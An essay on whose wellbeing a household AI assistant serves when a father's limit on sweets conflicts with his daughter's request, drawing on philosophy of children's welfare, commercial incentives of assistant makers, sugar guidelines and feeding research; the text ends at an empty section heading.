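# Whose wellbeing a home assistant should serve when a parent's dietary limits conflict with a child's preferences

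## What do the parent and the child disagree about?

A home assistant is an AI system, such as a speaker, a kitchen system or a robot, that answers, orders, unlocks, cooks or fetches for the people in a household. Usually several people share it, and eventually two of them want different things from it. Food is an easy example, because parents limit what children may eat and children ask for food outside those limits. Philosophers, feeding researchers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of the question of whose wellbeing the assistant should serve.

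Most of the discussion uses one example, in which a nine-year-old asks the kitchen assistant for chocolate biscuits at five o'clock. Her father's rule is one sweet a day, after dinner. The assistant can unlock the cupboard, suggest other food, order groceries, answer her questions and message her father.

According to FOX 13's *Kindergartner accidentally orders dollhouse, cookies with Amazon’s Alexa* (2017), a six-year-old in Dallas asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to order her a dollhouse and cookies, and it did. Her mother found out when an expensive dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived. The device acted for whoever was speaking, and nobody had settled whether that was the person it worked for. The episode is nearly ten years old, so it doesn't show what current products let a child do.

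### Who gives the instruction and who benefits

A principal is a person whose instructions the assistant is meant to act on. The father is one because he set the rule. His daughter is probably one too, at least for some purposes, since the household presumably expects the assistant to respond when she asks for a song or help with fractions.

Much of the technology is designed for a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has only one slot for "the user", so when several people speak, the software combines their names and messages in that slot. They propose treating each user as an independent principal with an authority level, some private information and a utility function, which scores how well an outcome suits that user. The score covers task success, privacy and preference satisfaction. By that measure,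 a girl who asks for biscuits and gets them has done well. Whether the biscuits were good for her counts only if somebody in the household has a preference about it.

A second term is therefore needed. A beneficiary is a person whose good the assistant's action is meant to serve, whether or not that person gave the instruction. The literature on fiduciaries (trustees, agents and others who exercise judgement over someone else's interests) often treats the two roles as one. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that this literature uses either term for the party whose interests are at stake. That works when a client hires an adviser for himself, but in a family the person who gives an instruction is often not the person it should serve.

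Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a design contest for home robots, set in an imaginary household of a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. Seven teams tried, but only one submitted a full entry. Its robot acted as an extension of the mother and did only what she would accept. In one scene the daughter asks it to take chocolate to the baby while the dog is in the room, and the robot refuses because chocolate could harm the dog. The mother is the robot's only principal, but the refusal benefits the dog, which cannot give instructions.

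The distinction also guards against treating the child only as someone pressing the assistant for concessions, when the assistant is also supposed to look after her. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) separates the principal an agent represents from the other people it talks to, who may pressure or flatter it to win concessions the principal never authorised. One of its examples is a purchasing agent that haggles with a vendor. A nine-year-old who wheedles for biscuits closely resembles that vendor, but a purchasing agent has no duty to look after the vendor, whereas the father's rule is, at least on its face, for his daughter's benefit.

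The remaining terms concern the girl. Her preference is what she wants or would choose, which at five o'clock is clearly the biscuits. Her wellbeing is how well her life goes for her, now and later. This includes her enjoyment of the biscuits, her appetite at dinner, her teeth, and perhaps how she will feel about sweets when she is fifteen. Giving her what she wants may or may not improve her wellbeing, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns developers against attending to users' preferences or intentions alone. Her autonomy is her capacity to make choices for her own reasons. At nine, this capacity is partial and growing. She can explain why she wants the biscuits, make a bargain about them and sometimes keep to it.

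### Three disagreements behind one request

The child asks for food from the cupboard, and the parent's rule forbids it. At least three different disagreements could lead to this same exchange.

A father and daughter may disagree about what is good for her. She thinks two biscuits will do her no harm, because she has been running about all afternoon and dinner is a long way off. He thinks that sweets at five spoil her appetite and that a habit is forming. Either of them could be wrong. He would have no reason to refuse if she persuaded him, but she might still want the biscuits after agreeing that they were bad for her.

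The parent and the child may disagree about how much health should count against taste. In *The child brain computes and utilizes internalized maternal choices*, Lim, Cherry and colleagues (2016) studied 25 children aged 8 to 14. After three hours without food, the children rated sixty foods for taste and healthiness. Then, in a brain scanner, they accepted or refused each food once for themselves and once as they thought their mothers would choose for them. Their own choices followed taste and had no significant link to their own health ratings, while their guesses about their mothers rested mainly on health. When a food was healthy but not tasty, or tasty but unhealthy, the children made the healthy choice in about 17% of their own choices and about 68% of the choices they attributed to their mothers.

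This is a small laboratory study, and the researchers told the children to choose by how much they wanted to eat the food, which encourages answers based on taste. A child can also rate a biscuit as unhealthy without agreeing that she should not have it now. Still, the children could tell which foods were unhealthy, and what they imagined their mothers would decide helped to predict their own choices even after the researchers accounted for how much they liked the food. So when a child asks for biscuits, the request alone is poor evidence that she disputes the reason for the rule.

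The rule may also serve the father's own interests. Biscuits cost money, arguments about them are tiring, and he may want everyone to sit down hungry to the same meal. Snuggs, Houston-Price and Harvey (2019), in *Development of a Parental Feeding Goal Measure*, asked 1,140 parents and carers how strongly they agreed with statements about their aims for their child's meals. Among those with children aged 4 to 10, avoiding stress and conflict scored highest, at 4.31 on a five-point scale. Having the family eat the same food scored 4.25, and keeping costs down scored 3.97. Parents have these aims at least partly for their own sake.

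The survey figures support the conclusion that parents commonly have aims of their own when feeding their children, alongside the child's health. They do not show that parents put quiet above health. The researchers left the general statements about health out of the final questionnaire because nearly everyone endorsed them. The respondents were also mostly well-educated women, and parents under more financial strain might well answer differently about price.

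A parent who wants quiet may sometimes relax the rule, for example by allowing a biscuit at five o'clock. Snuggs and colleagues cite a study in which parents who tried to avoid conflict at mealtimes gave in to their children's demands more often.

The assistant faces different questions in these cases. When the father and daughter disagree about what is good for her, or when she accepts his point but wants the biscuits anyway, the child is the beneficiary on either side. Keeping the cupboard shut is meant to protect her health, while opening it is meant to give her pleasure or a say in her own life. The assistant can't settle either case by weighing the father's wellbeing against hers, because his isn't at stake. The dispute is over who decides. In the first case, the assistant must determine whose judgement of her good to act on, and in the second, whether her present wish or his rule should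 prevail. Siding with the father means overriding her for her own sake, which philosophers call paternalism and which needs its own justification.

The father's wellbeing conflicts with the child's only when the rule serves him. Then it makes sense to ask how much his quiet hour or his grocery budget matters compared with her pleasure.

The father always has something at stake in what his daughter eats, because if she got a toothache he would lose a night's sleep and have to pay the dentist. He would have these problems only if she were harmed, but he would want an hour without arguments even if the biscuits were perfectly good for her.

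A rule such as "one sweet a day, after dinner" doesn't include the reason for it. One way to find the reason is to ask whether the father would keep the rule if biscuits cost nothing, if his daughter were eating alone that evening, or if she never complained about going without. Neither I nor an assistant could reliably guess his answers, so he is the one to ask. His reason affects even what to offer her instead. If he is protecting her appetite, a filling snack is no better than a biscuit, but if he is trying to save money, anything cheap that is already in the cupboard will do.

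Many fathers would probably give more than one reason. A father may want a shared meal for himself and also think it may be good for the child. Snuggs and colleagues cite research linking frequent family meals to a higher intake of fruit and vegetables. A single rule can therefore involve all of these disagreements at once, and the father himself may not have worked out how much each contributes.

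### Why an assistant is neither a lock nor a babysitter

A lock on the cupboard would also keep the biscuits from her, and it would leave the father answerable for everything about the rule. An assistant has to interpret the rule, deciding whether a chocolate cereal bar counts as a sweet and whether a toffee from her grandmother at four uses up today's allowance. It can also persuade her, by making an apple sound appealing or by explaining why the rule exists, and it can tell her father that she asked. Any of these can go well or badly for her even if she never gets the biscuits. For example, a child who learns that every request reaches her father may stop asking the assistant about food.

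A babysitter does all of this too, and parents have long given babysitters such rules. But the father hires the babysitter, and she uses her own judgement, which no company can rewrite overnight. He buys the assistant and chooses its settings, but other people designed it and continue to change it. Lange makes the general point that the developer chose every feature of an assistant, maintains it and may revise it. Teachers and doctors also exercise discretion over people who depend on them, but unlike the developer, they cannot set and revise the terms of the relationship on their own.

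*A Common Kitchen Appliance Is Now Displaying Ads* (Shibu, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Samsung is testing advertisements on the screens of some of its refrigerators in the United States. The banners arrived in a software update after customers had bought the refrigerators, though owners can switch them off. LG, Whirlpool and GE Appliances told the Journal that they intend to keep advertisements off their own devices. Makers differ on this commercial choice, which Samsung made for the owners of its refrigerators.

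The maker is therefore involved in what happens at the cupboard, and it has commercial interests there. Amazon reports that customers with Alexa+, the newer version of its assistant, complete purchases on Echo Show screens at three times the rate of customers with the original Alexa. Alexa+ learns customers' dietary needs and reorders groceries when they ask. Digiday's *Amazon's shopping agent now takes orders by text* describes an agent whose suggestions are set to include sponsored products, though purchases it completes on its own will stay free of advertising. AdExchanger's *Amazon Gets Conversational With New Agentic Ad Formats And Brand Controls* describes Branded Conversations, an ad format in which clicking a sponsored prompt such as "Help me decide" starts a dialogue that draws on material from the brand.

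This means that a maker can sell suggestions, even though making one looks like the gentlest thing an assistant can do for a hungry nine-year-old. None of it is evidence that an assistant has talked a child into biscuits, and a higher rate of purchases may only mean that the newer version works better.

Lange argues that a conflict of interest matters even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from breaches her duty of loyalty even if the venture succeeds, because she made the decision with a conflict of interest. Likewise, if a kitchen assistant recommends a snack because a brand paid for the recommendation, the assistant's maker has failed the family, even if the snack falls within the father's rule and the girl enjoys it. Lange limits the argument to assistants that people come to rely on over an extended period, and a kitchen assistant used daily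 seems a reasonable candidate. Whether companies whose business depends on such conflicts can be fiduciaries at all is still disputed.

The commercial interest of the assistant's maker does not consistently favour the father or the daughter. The maker might sell more biscuits if the assistant sided with the daughter, but keep a paying customer happy if it sided with the father. The assistant could therefore side with either of them for a reason unrelated to the wellbeing of anyone in the house.

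*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists four parties in any such arrangement: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. In a household, "the user" is several people. Besides the father and daughter, there may be another parent with a different rule, or a younger brother who will want whatever his sister gets. Brands pay the developer, and society has an interest in children's health. An Amazon director told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that Alexa is "built for the whole household, not just one person", which leaves open what it should do when the household disagrees. Lange considers one user and one developer at a time, and leaves conflicts between users whose interests cannot all be served to later work.

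## What is good for a child, beyond getting what the child wants?

Philosophers have three main answers to what makes a life go well for the person living it: pleasure, getting what she wants, and having things that are good for her whether or not she wants them. Most of these philosophers had adults in mind. Skelton (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, applied the theories to young children and found a problem with each. The biscuits are also a fair test, since the nine-year-old wants them and would enjoy them, but they may still be bad for her.

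### Pleasure, desire and lists of goods

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in a surplus of pleasure over pain. On this view, the biscuits are good for the girl so far as she enjoys them, and bad for her only so far as they lead to pain or lost pleasure, such as a toothache or a dinner she is too full to enjoy. If the pleasure outweighs these in the long run, she is better off with the biscuits. Skelton thinks hedonism is an attractive account of young children's wellbeing. Relieving a small child's pain is plainly good for her, and so is letting her get excited about the Easter Bunny.

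Robert Nozick's experience machine poses a problem for hedonism, the view that only happiness is good for a child. The machine is an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like, though nothing they experience is real. Skelton imagines a child in it, with simulated friends and simulated loving parents. If happiness were all that mattered for her, her real parents would feel a strong pull to plug her in, but hardly any parents would. He also compares an afternoon with friends and an afternoon of television that bring a child equal happiness, then and later. Most people still think the afternoon with friends is better for her. A hedonist can reply that habit and upbringing produce such intuitions. But they might equally produce the intuition that pleasure is good, so the reply undermines hedonism as well.

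Desire theories hold that a person is better off when she gets what she wants, with stronger desires counting for more. The girl wants the biscuits, so getting them is good for her unless it frustrates something she wants more. An assistant could apply this theory easily, because the request contains most of the information it needs. But Bagattini and Macleod observe in *The Nature of Children's Well-Being* that children often do not understand what they want, so their desires are a weak guide to their happiness. Skelton adds that a young child may have too few desires to cover everything that matters to her. For example, she may never have wished for real friends rather than simulated ones, but she would still lose something in the machine.

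Her desires also change quickly, and the people who feed her help shape them. If her father had never bought chocolate biscuits, she might be asking for raisins. This is a problem for a theory that measures her good by her desires, because her father or the assistant could then improve her life simply by getting her to want less. On that theory, talking her into an apple would be as good for her as fetching the biscuit, as long as she came to want the apple as much.

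Adults only partly create these tastes. According to Fit Is Feminist Issue's *Eat me, drink me*, children offered a choice prefer sugar, fat and salt without being taught to, though they are fairly good at judging how much to eat when all the food offered is healthy.

Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed and reasoning well. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for the girl is what an informed version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. Skelton objects that informing a child to that degree turns her into an adult, who may care more about the grown woman than about the child. At thirty-five, she might refuse the biscuits because she regrets her dental bills, or allow them because she remembers a joyless kitchen, but neither answer settles what is good for her at nine. The objection is strongest for toddlers, who have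 no settled values to uncover. A nine-year-old has some, and a modest version of the test seems usable, such as asking whether she would still want the biscuits if she remembered that dinner was pancakes.

Objective-list theories name things that are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Samantha Brennan, a philosopher at Western University in Canada, has drawn up such a list for children, which Skelton quotes in *Children's Prudential Value*. It includes imaginative play, relationships with other children and with adults, time outdoors, physical affection, music and art, health, and bodily pleasure. The biscuits give bodily pleasure but may harm the child's health, and because the list has no weights, we can't tell from it which matters more in this case.

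A girl can also have most of the goods on a list, such as good food, fresh air and worthwhile hobbies, but if she enjoys none of them, she doesn't seem to be doing well. Skelton describes a child who works hard at ice hockey, loves it, earns a place on the top team and then feels nothing. A parent might tell her to finish the season for her teammates' sake, but could hardly say it was for her own good if he knew it would bring her no happiness.

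Skelton's own theory combines happiness with a list of goods. A young child fares well when she is happy in something worthwhile, and he names intellectual activity, loving relationships and play. But a child who enjoys a sweet drink also seems a little better off, though the drink is not on the list. He accepts this and calls it "low fare", a lesser kind of wellbeing than the "full fare" of happiness in something worthwhile. *Children's Prudential Value* describes a later, stricter version, in which happiness without a worthwhile object is at best useful for getting other goods. The earlier version is easier to believe. A biscuit that the girl eats alone by the cupboard does her some small good, but baking it with her grandmother or sharing it with a friend after football does her much more.

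### Whether childhood has its own goods

Skelton argues that wellbeing is different for young children than for adults. Theories made for adults rely on long-term projects, considered choices and relationships between equals, which young children can't manage. He sees no reason why one theory must cover everybody. The best objection is that a flexible enough theory might. Richard Kraut holds that people of any age flourish by developing and enjoying their physical, social, sensory, emotional and intellectual powers. A toddler and a judge have different powers, so this one theory can explain why different things are good for them.

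Kraut's approach also avoids the awkward question of when a child moves from one theory to the other. Skelton distinguishes young children, such as toddlers, from older ones, such as adolescents, but a nine-year-old is neither a toddler nor an adolescent. He says a theory for older children should make room for their agency. In *Tiny happy people faring well* (2015), a short piece for his university, he expects the kinds of goods and their weights to change, perhaps a great deal, as a child develops. For the girl at the cupboard, this probably means that having some say over her snack is already part of her good, though a smaller part than it will be at sixteen.

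Brennan asks where the value of childhood goods comes from. She points out that people discussing corporal punishment often ask whether it works but leave aside what it does to the childhood in which it happens. If some childhood goods are valuable apart from their contribution to adult life, such arguments are incomplete. As with her list, the difficulty is deciding how much these goods count when they compete with preparation for adulthood. Brennan herself says that we need to know the relative weights.

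Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift claim that sexual innocence and a steady sense of being carefree are good only in childhood, or much more readily available then. Skelton notes that Brennan's 2014 defence of her list doesn't go so far. He thinks it is enough that play is good for a child now, whether or not it is also good for her father. He would treat carefreeness as a means to happiness, or as something that improves an activity the child already enjoys. Either way, it matters to how an assistant talks about food. If the assistant recited the sugar content every time the girl asked for food, it might improve her diet but leave her worrying about what she eats. That worry would be a loss at nine even if it had gone by twelve.

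Gheaus (2015), in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, agrees that childhood is good in itself but denies that its goods are only for children. Adults also enjoy play, curiosity and aimless afternoons, and we admire artists and scientists who keep a child's sense of wonder. Adults who go without these things often do so because they work long hours. Gheaus still sees reasons not to skip childhood. Its goods come more easily to children and are hard to find afterwards, and they help a child to develop, so an adult who missed them can't simply catch up. This answers the objection that, if adults can have all of childhood's goods, it might seem sensible to take a pill, once imagined by Brennan, that turns newborns into adults.

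Gheaus reserves the phrase "intrinsic goods of childhood" for things that contribute directly to a good childhood and also have some developmental value. A chocolate biscuit hardly qualifies, but choosing, sharing or bargaining for one might.

### What unhealthy food is good for

Anne Barnhill, who works on the ethics of food policy, and three colleagues argue in *The Value of Unhealthy Eating and the Ethics of Healthy Eating Policies* (2014) that unhealthy eating can have value for individuals and groups even though it is bad for their health. Debates about food policy usually focus on whether people choose unhealthy food freely and knowing the facts. In *The Value of Unhealthy Eating and the Limits of Paternalism*, Barnhill, King and colleagues think this is the wrong ideal for food, and would ask what value the eating has for people and what its drawbacks are. Their approach suits the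 biscuit dispute because a nine-year-old's choices are only partly informed.

Barnhill and Bonotti (2022) give two examples from family life in *Healthy Eating Policy and Political Philosophy*. In the first, a tired parent can cook a healthy dinner that the children may refuse, or heat a frozen pizza and spend the time on homework and conversation with them. In the second, a teenager at the supermarket asks for a bag of Cheetos, which her mother can afford after having to refuse her a phone, new shoes and money for a school trip. Saying yes pleases the daughter and also benefits the mother, who gets to feel that she can provide.

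Custom and comfort matter as well, though the evidence here comes from adults. In *Lay perceptions of diabetes mellitus and prevention costs and benefits*, an interview study in Singapore, a man in his fifties explained that every Chinese celebration involves food and that refusing a dish insults the host. Other participants ate to calm down when they were upset. Children go to celebrations too, and a girl who turns down her grandmother's toffee may hurt her grandmother's feelings. The case for comfort is weaker. *Perspectives on Healthy Eating of Adult Populations in High-Income Countries*, a review of interview research, cites work suggesting that people under stress may pursue tempting food out of habit, whether or not they enjoy it. A biscuit after a bad day at school could be a real comfort or the start of such a habit, and an assistant that only sees the child take the biscuit couldn't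 tell which.

One could object that the value often lies in something other than the food. The pizza is worth having because it saves time, and a healthy meal that took four minutes would do as well or better. Barnhill and Bonotti largely agree, since they suggest subsidising convenient healthy meals. They also accept that many people's diets undermine their own goals. The objection works less well for birthdays, because children would notice if melon replaced the cake.

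So a rule that counts only health gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases. It forbids cake at a party and makes no distinction between a snack with friends and the same snack alone. The father's limit of one sweet a day leaves reasonable room for pleasure, though it doesn't minimise sugar. An assistant that tried to maximise the girl's health would be stricter than he is.

### Pleasure now and health later

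Skelton writes in *Children and Well-Being* that raising a child means serving her interests both at the time and over time. These can conflict, and it is tempting to put her future interests first automatically because the future is longer.

Michael Slote argued that the successes and misfortunes typical of childhood count for little in the value of a whole life. In his example, we learn that a happy and successful statesman had a miserable childhood, but we still think his life was fortunate. Henry Sidgwick had taken the opposite view, that a good's timing does not in itself affect its value, and Skelton sides with him. Slote uses examples like scout badges and team captaincies, and his argument looks much weaker for a close childhood friendship. Katie Ledecky won Olympic gold at fifteen, and it would be odd to say that the medal counted for less because she was young. When a child's success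 does matter less than an adult's, Skelton suspects the reason is that it involved less choice and effort.

A biscuit gives the girl only a small pleasure, as it would a forty-year-old, and her age is no reason to disregard it.

The same neutrality explains why a later disease counts now. If she develops diabetes at fifty, the illness will be part of the life she is already living. David Velleman's work suggests an objection, since he argues that a creature unable to think of itself as lasting through time can fare well or badly only at particular moments, and this seems to cover young children. Skelton finds this hard to accept, because when we say a child soldier has had a bad childhood, we mean more than a series of bad moments. In any case, the argument seems not to cover a nine-year-old, who can look forward to Saturday and dread the dentist.

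It is reasonable to give an uncertain future harm less weight, and one biscuit has almost no effect on anyone's health at fifty. But the father is deciding on a habit, and a biscuit every school day for five years comes to roughly a thousand. The pleasures she would miss add up too, though to less than it first appears, because his rule still allows a sweet after dinner and excludes only the extra one. The harm depends partly on what the biscuits replace. Barnhill and Bonotti cite a global estimate that better diets could reduce deaths by 20%, and the main dietary risks they list are too much sodium, too little whole grain and too little fruit, not too much sugar. That list suggests a biscuit is more of a worry if she eats it instead of an apple than if she eats both.

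For larger trades between childhood and adulthood, Gheaus compares two worlds in which heavy snow closes the schools. In one the children play in the snow for hours, and in the other they do extra homework sent by email and become slightly more prosperous adults. People from the first world say they would never swap, while people from the second may not understand what the others are talking about. Gheaus concludes that a good adulthood can't make up for a miserable childhood, and she would give the children their snow day. Refusing a child a biscuit doesn't make her childhood miserable, so the argument doesn't rule out small sacrifices for later health, but it does rule out running a childhood entirely for the benefit of the future adult. It also casts doubt on asking the grown-up daughter whether the rule was worth it, because the rule will have helped to form her answer.

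### What the assistant can know

To serve the girl's wellbeing, the assistant would need to know how much she would enjoy the biscuits and whether they were part of an occasion, such as a friend's visit. It would also need to know whether she was hungry, what she had eaten since breakfast, how healthy her teeth were, and how a year of getting biscuits whenever she asked would affect her health and her feelings about food.

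A home assistant can observe a little of a child's wellbeing directly, through her words, the time, the grocery orders and a record of when the cupboard opened. It can also ask her how she feels. Skelton thinks that even a very young child can judge her own feelings with reasonable authority, and that her speech and behaviour help to confirm what she reports. But a child who wants biscuits has a strong reason to exaggerate her hunger.

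The assistant can't see what the girl eats at school or what her friend's mother gives her in the car. Her father may know what the dentist said, and the girl knows what kind of day she has had, so the assistant would often learn more by asking them than by monitoring the cupboard. Nobody in the house can observe her health at fifty, and the assistant could at best estimate it from averages for other children, who had different parents and ate different food. Even with all these facts, it would still have to decide how much an afternoon's pleasure counts against a slightly higher chance of a filling, which it could not work out from more data about the girl.

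## What do food limits do to children?

The father hopes that his limit will improve what his daughter eats. Researchers who study how parents feed children call limiting a child's access to particular foods "restriction", and they have mostly studied it in children younger than nine. Eating less sugar could well be good for her even if forbidding it doesn't get her to eat less, especially at a friend's house. The evidence about sugar itself is stronger than the evidence about forbidding it.

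### How much sugar is too much

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2015) advises adults and children to get less than 10% of their energy from free sugars. It says that going below 5%, or roughly 25 grams a day, would bring additional benefits. Free sugars are those that a manufacturer, a cook or the eater adds to food, plus the sugars in honey, syrups and fruit juice. The sugar in whole fruit and milk doesn't count. For a nine-year-old who eats about 1,700 kilocalories a day, the two limits come to roughly 42 and 21 grams, at four kilocalories per gram of sugar. Two chocolate biscuits fit within either limit, though perhaps not on a day that also includes juice and a sweetened yoghurt.

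The BMJ summarised the evidence behind these figures. Adults who eat less sugar weigh less, children who drink the most sweetened drinks are more likely to be overweight, and tooth decay is more common when free sugars exceed 10% of energy. The evidence about teeth is probably more relevant to a biscuit, because the finding about children's weight concerns drinks.

The newest American advice, the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, is much stricter. It says that no amount of added sugar belongs in a healthy diet and that people should avoid packaged cookies and candy. According to a commentary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, also titled *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, the previous edition allowed up to 10% of daily calories from added sugar and told parents to keep it from children only until the age of 2. The new edition raises that age to 10. By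 this standard, the father is too lenient in allowing a sweet every day, at least until his daughter's next birthday. The Nutrition Policy Institute at the University of California grants that the advice for children aged 5 to 10 may make sense for physical health, but criticises it as a dramatic change that overlooks other things. An assistant told to "follow official guidance" would therefore have to choose an authority first, since the biscuits fit within WHO's limits but not the American guidelines.

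The best recent evidence that early sugar matters comes from a natural experiment. Britain rationed sugar until September 1953, at levels within current dietary guidelines, and consumption nearly doubled as soon as rationing ended. Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) used an event study to compare adults in UK Biobank, a large British health database, who were conceived just before rationing ended with those conceived just after. The two groups should be alike in most respects except how much sugar they were exposed to early in life. USC's *Restricting sugar before birth and in early childhood greatly reduces risk* reports that people who lived under rationing during their first thousand days after conception had up to 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes and up to 20% lower risk of high blood pressure. Rationing before birth was enough to lower the risks, and continued rationing after birth lowered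 them further.

*Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* applied the same idea to heart disease in 63,433 UK Biobank participants. People exposed to rationing from the womb to the age of one or two had a hazard ratio of 0.80 for cardiovascular disease (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.90). At any given age, they developed the disease at roughly four-fifths the rate of people who never lived under rationing.

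These effects are large, but they come from limits on sugar up to about the second birthday. The girl at the cupboard is nine, and neither study compares people by how much sugar they ate at that age. Unlike a father's rule, rationing limited what every family could buy, so a child wasn't the only one at school without biscuits, and her parents weren't the ones refusing her. The studies support keeping the supply of sugar low in early life, but they don't test what happens when an adult refuses a child food she can see.

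### Forbidden snacks in the laboratory

Experiments have tested the "forbidden fruit effect", the hypothesis that children want a food more because they can't have it. In *Restricting access to palatable foods affects children's behavioral response* (1999), Fisher and Birch gave preschoolers in a childcare programme two similar foods and restricted access to one of them. Restriction made the children respond more to that food, choose it more and eat more of it. Because the foods were so similar, taste alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

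*Do not eat the red food!* (2007) describes a randomised experiment in two phases. In the first phase, some children could not eat a particular snack while others could, and in the second phase everyone could eat it. Desire for the snack rose in the children who had faced the ban and stayed level in the rest. The two groups did not then differ significantly in how much of the snack they ate, but it made up a larger share of everything the previously restricted children ate. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a ban makes children want a food more, but rather weak evidence that it makes them eat more of it.

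The researchers also asked how much parents restricted food at home. Children whose parents restricted it very little or a great deal ate more calories during the experiment than children whose parents restricted it moderately. The researchers didn't randomly assign parents to levels of restriction, so this comparison can't show that moderate restriction caused the lower intake.

Jansen, Mulkens and colleagues (2008), in *From the Garden of Eden to the land of plenty*, then tried the same thing with fruit. Restricting fruit increased how much fruit children ate, and restricting sweets increased how many sweets they ate, so the effect apparently doesn't depend on sugar. There is also some evidence that regular access to a snack reduces children's desire for it. In *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, children who ate the same snack every day for three weeks wanted it less afterwards,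 while a control group did not change. Each group had about forty children. Children may therefore tire of a biscuit that is always available, though they can still ask for a different kind.

Children also differ in how strongly they react to food limits. According to *Factors Influencing Children's Eating Behaviours*, restriction increased intake most among children who had low inhibitory control, found the restricted food highly rewarding and had already experienced restriction by their parents. A parent might well be strictest with a child like this.

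All of these experiments lasted days or weeks, and where ages are known, the children were mostly younger than nine. A preschooler given a new ban by a researcher may behave differently from a girl who has lived with her father's rule for years and knows she will get a sweet after dinner. But the red-food experiment assigned its ban at random, so the children's greed can't have caused it.

### Pressure and rewards

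Parents also push food on children. When a child asks for biscuits, an adult often urges something else, and an assistant could easily do the same with an apple. In *‘Finish your soup’*, Galloway, Fiorito and colleagues (2006) tested the same preschoolers with and without pressure to finish their food, which took the form of a request. The children ate significantly more when nobody made the request.

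Surveys of ordinary families have less striking results. *The influence of parental practices on child promotive and preventive food consumption* reviewed 22 studies of parental pressure and healthy eating. Fourteen found no significant link, six linked pressure with less healthy food, and two linked it with more. Pressure seems a poor way to get a child to eat well, but the surveys don't show that it usually does much damage.

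Research on food rewards is particularly relevant to the father's rule. "One sweet a day, after dinner" sets a time, while "You can have a sweet if you finish your dinner" makes the sweet a reward for eating. A tired parent can slide from the first to the second without noticing. Researchers call the second practice instrumental feeding, and measure it by asking parents, for example, whether they bribe a child with pudding to finish the main course. Kininmonth, Herle and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal associations between parental feeding practices and child eating behaviours*, followed 1,858 British twins from about 15 months to 5 years. Toddlers whose parents used more instrumental feeding showed larger increases in emotional overeating (eating more when upset). Parents of toddlers who already overate when upset also increased their use of food as a reward. Both effects were small, with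 a standardised coefficient of 0.09 in each direction. An assistant applying the father's rule should probably allow the sweet after dinner regardless of how much the child has eaten.

### Do strict parents cause the appetite?

Laboratory studies can't show what a rule does over several years, so researchers also follow families at home. Hübner and Bartelmeß (2024), in *Associations of sugar-related food parenting practices and parental feeding styles*, found nine longitudinal studies that examined restriction. The children were between 3 and 11, and the follow-ups ranged from ten months to six years. Most of the significant results were unfavourable. More restriction was linked to a stronger later preference for sweets, more unhealthy snacking and more emotional overeating. But in one study, girls whose parents restricted more at age 4 ate less energy-dense food at 7. The results for body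 weight were mixed. Two studies linked restriction to higher weight later, one linked it to lower weight, and two found no such effect.

One project included girls of the same age as the girl in the example. Eating Disorders Review describes how Leann Birch and her colleagues followed 197 girls in Pennsylvania at the ages of 5, 7 and 9. The girls ate a standard lunch, so that they weren't hungry, and then had free access to snacks. Daughters of restrictive mothers were more likely to eat when they weren't hungry. The article concludes that restriction can produce this pattern, but such a study can't establish that.

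A link between food restriction and overeating may reflect reverse causation. For example, a father may hide the biscuits because his daughter already eats them by the packet. *Food parenting and child snacking* reviews a 1999 study by Fisher of 71 parents and their children, aged 3 to 5. The families reported on restriction, and the researchers weighed the snacks the children ate when access was free. A link between the two could run either way. In the University of Georgia's *Restricted refreshments*, Birch found it "hard to talk cause and effect", since parents respond to a child's interest in food while the child responds to them.

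Following families over time only partly shows whether restriction makes children heavier. *Caregiver Feeding Practices and Late-Preschool BMI-for-Age z-Score Trajectories Among WIC-Enrolled Children* found that caregivers in an American nutrition programme who restricted food more had heavier children at the next assessment. But its models did not adjust for the child's earlier body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), so these children may already have been heavier.

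Genetic data can help show whether parents' feeding affects children or children affect how they are fed, because feeding can't change the genes a child was born with. Selzam, McAdams and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for gene-environment correlation in child feeding*, used a British twin study with genetic data on 10,346 children. They combined the common genetic variants linked to BMI into one score for each child. When the children were ten, parents of those with higher scores restricted their food more and put less pressure on them to eat. If the children's genes come before the feeding, some of the influence must run from child to parent.

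Another possible explanation is that heavier parents pass on their genes and are also stricter about food. To test this, Selzam and colleagues compared fraternal twins, who have the same parents but different genetic scores. The pattern held across the full set of pairs, although for restriction it was not significant among same-sex twins. The effects were tiny. A child who scored one standard deviation higher had parents who were 0.05 standard deviations more restrictive. But the score captures only about 4% of the variation in BMI, so it would miss most of any genetic influence. The team also compared identical with fraternal twins and estimated that children's genes accounted for 43% of the variation in restriction.

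In *Parental feeding practices as a response to child appetitive traits in toddlerhood*, Kininmonth, Herle and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in younger twins. They asked whether parents treat twins with different appetites differently, using reports from 1,858 families at 16 months and 1,010 at 5 years. Only 1.9% of parents at 16 months and 3.6% at 5 years reported restricting one twin's food more than the other's. Differences in pressure to eat were much more common, at 19% and 32%, and parents put more pressure on the twin with the poorer appetite. The researchers conclude that most feeding practices at these ages come from the parent's general approach.

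I don't think these findings flatly contradict each other. A ten-year-old has had longer to show her father what kind of eater she is. Parents of twins also can't easily give a biscuit to only one of them, so a shared rule may not reflect what they would do with an only child.

The long-term effects look small. *Bidirectional Associations between Parental Non-Responsive Feeding Practices and Child Eating Behaviors* pooled 14 longitudinal studies of controlling practices, including pressure, rewards and restriction. Of 94 tests for an effect of the parent on the child, 19 were significant. Chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but the correlations were weak. The father is therefore unlikely to do much lasting harm or good to his daughter's relationship with food by refusing her a biscuit.

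### Limits a child notices and limits she doesn't

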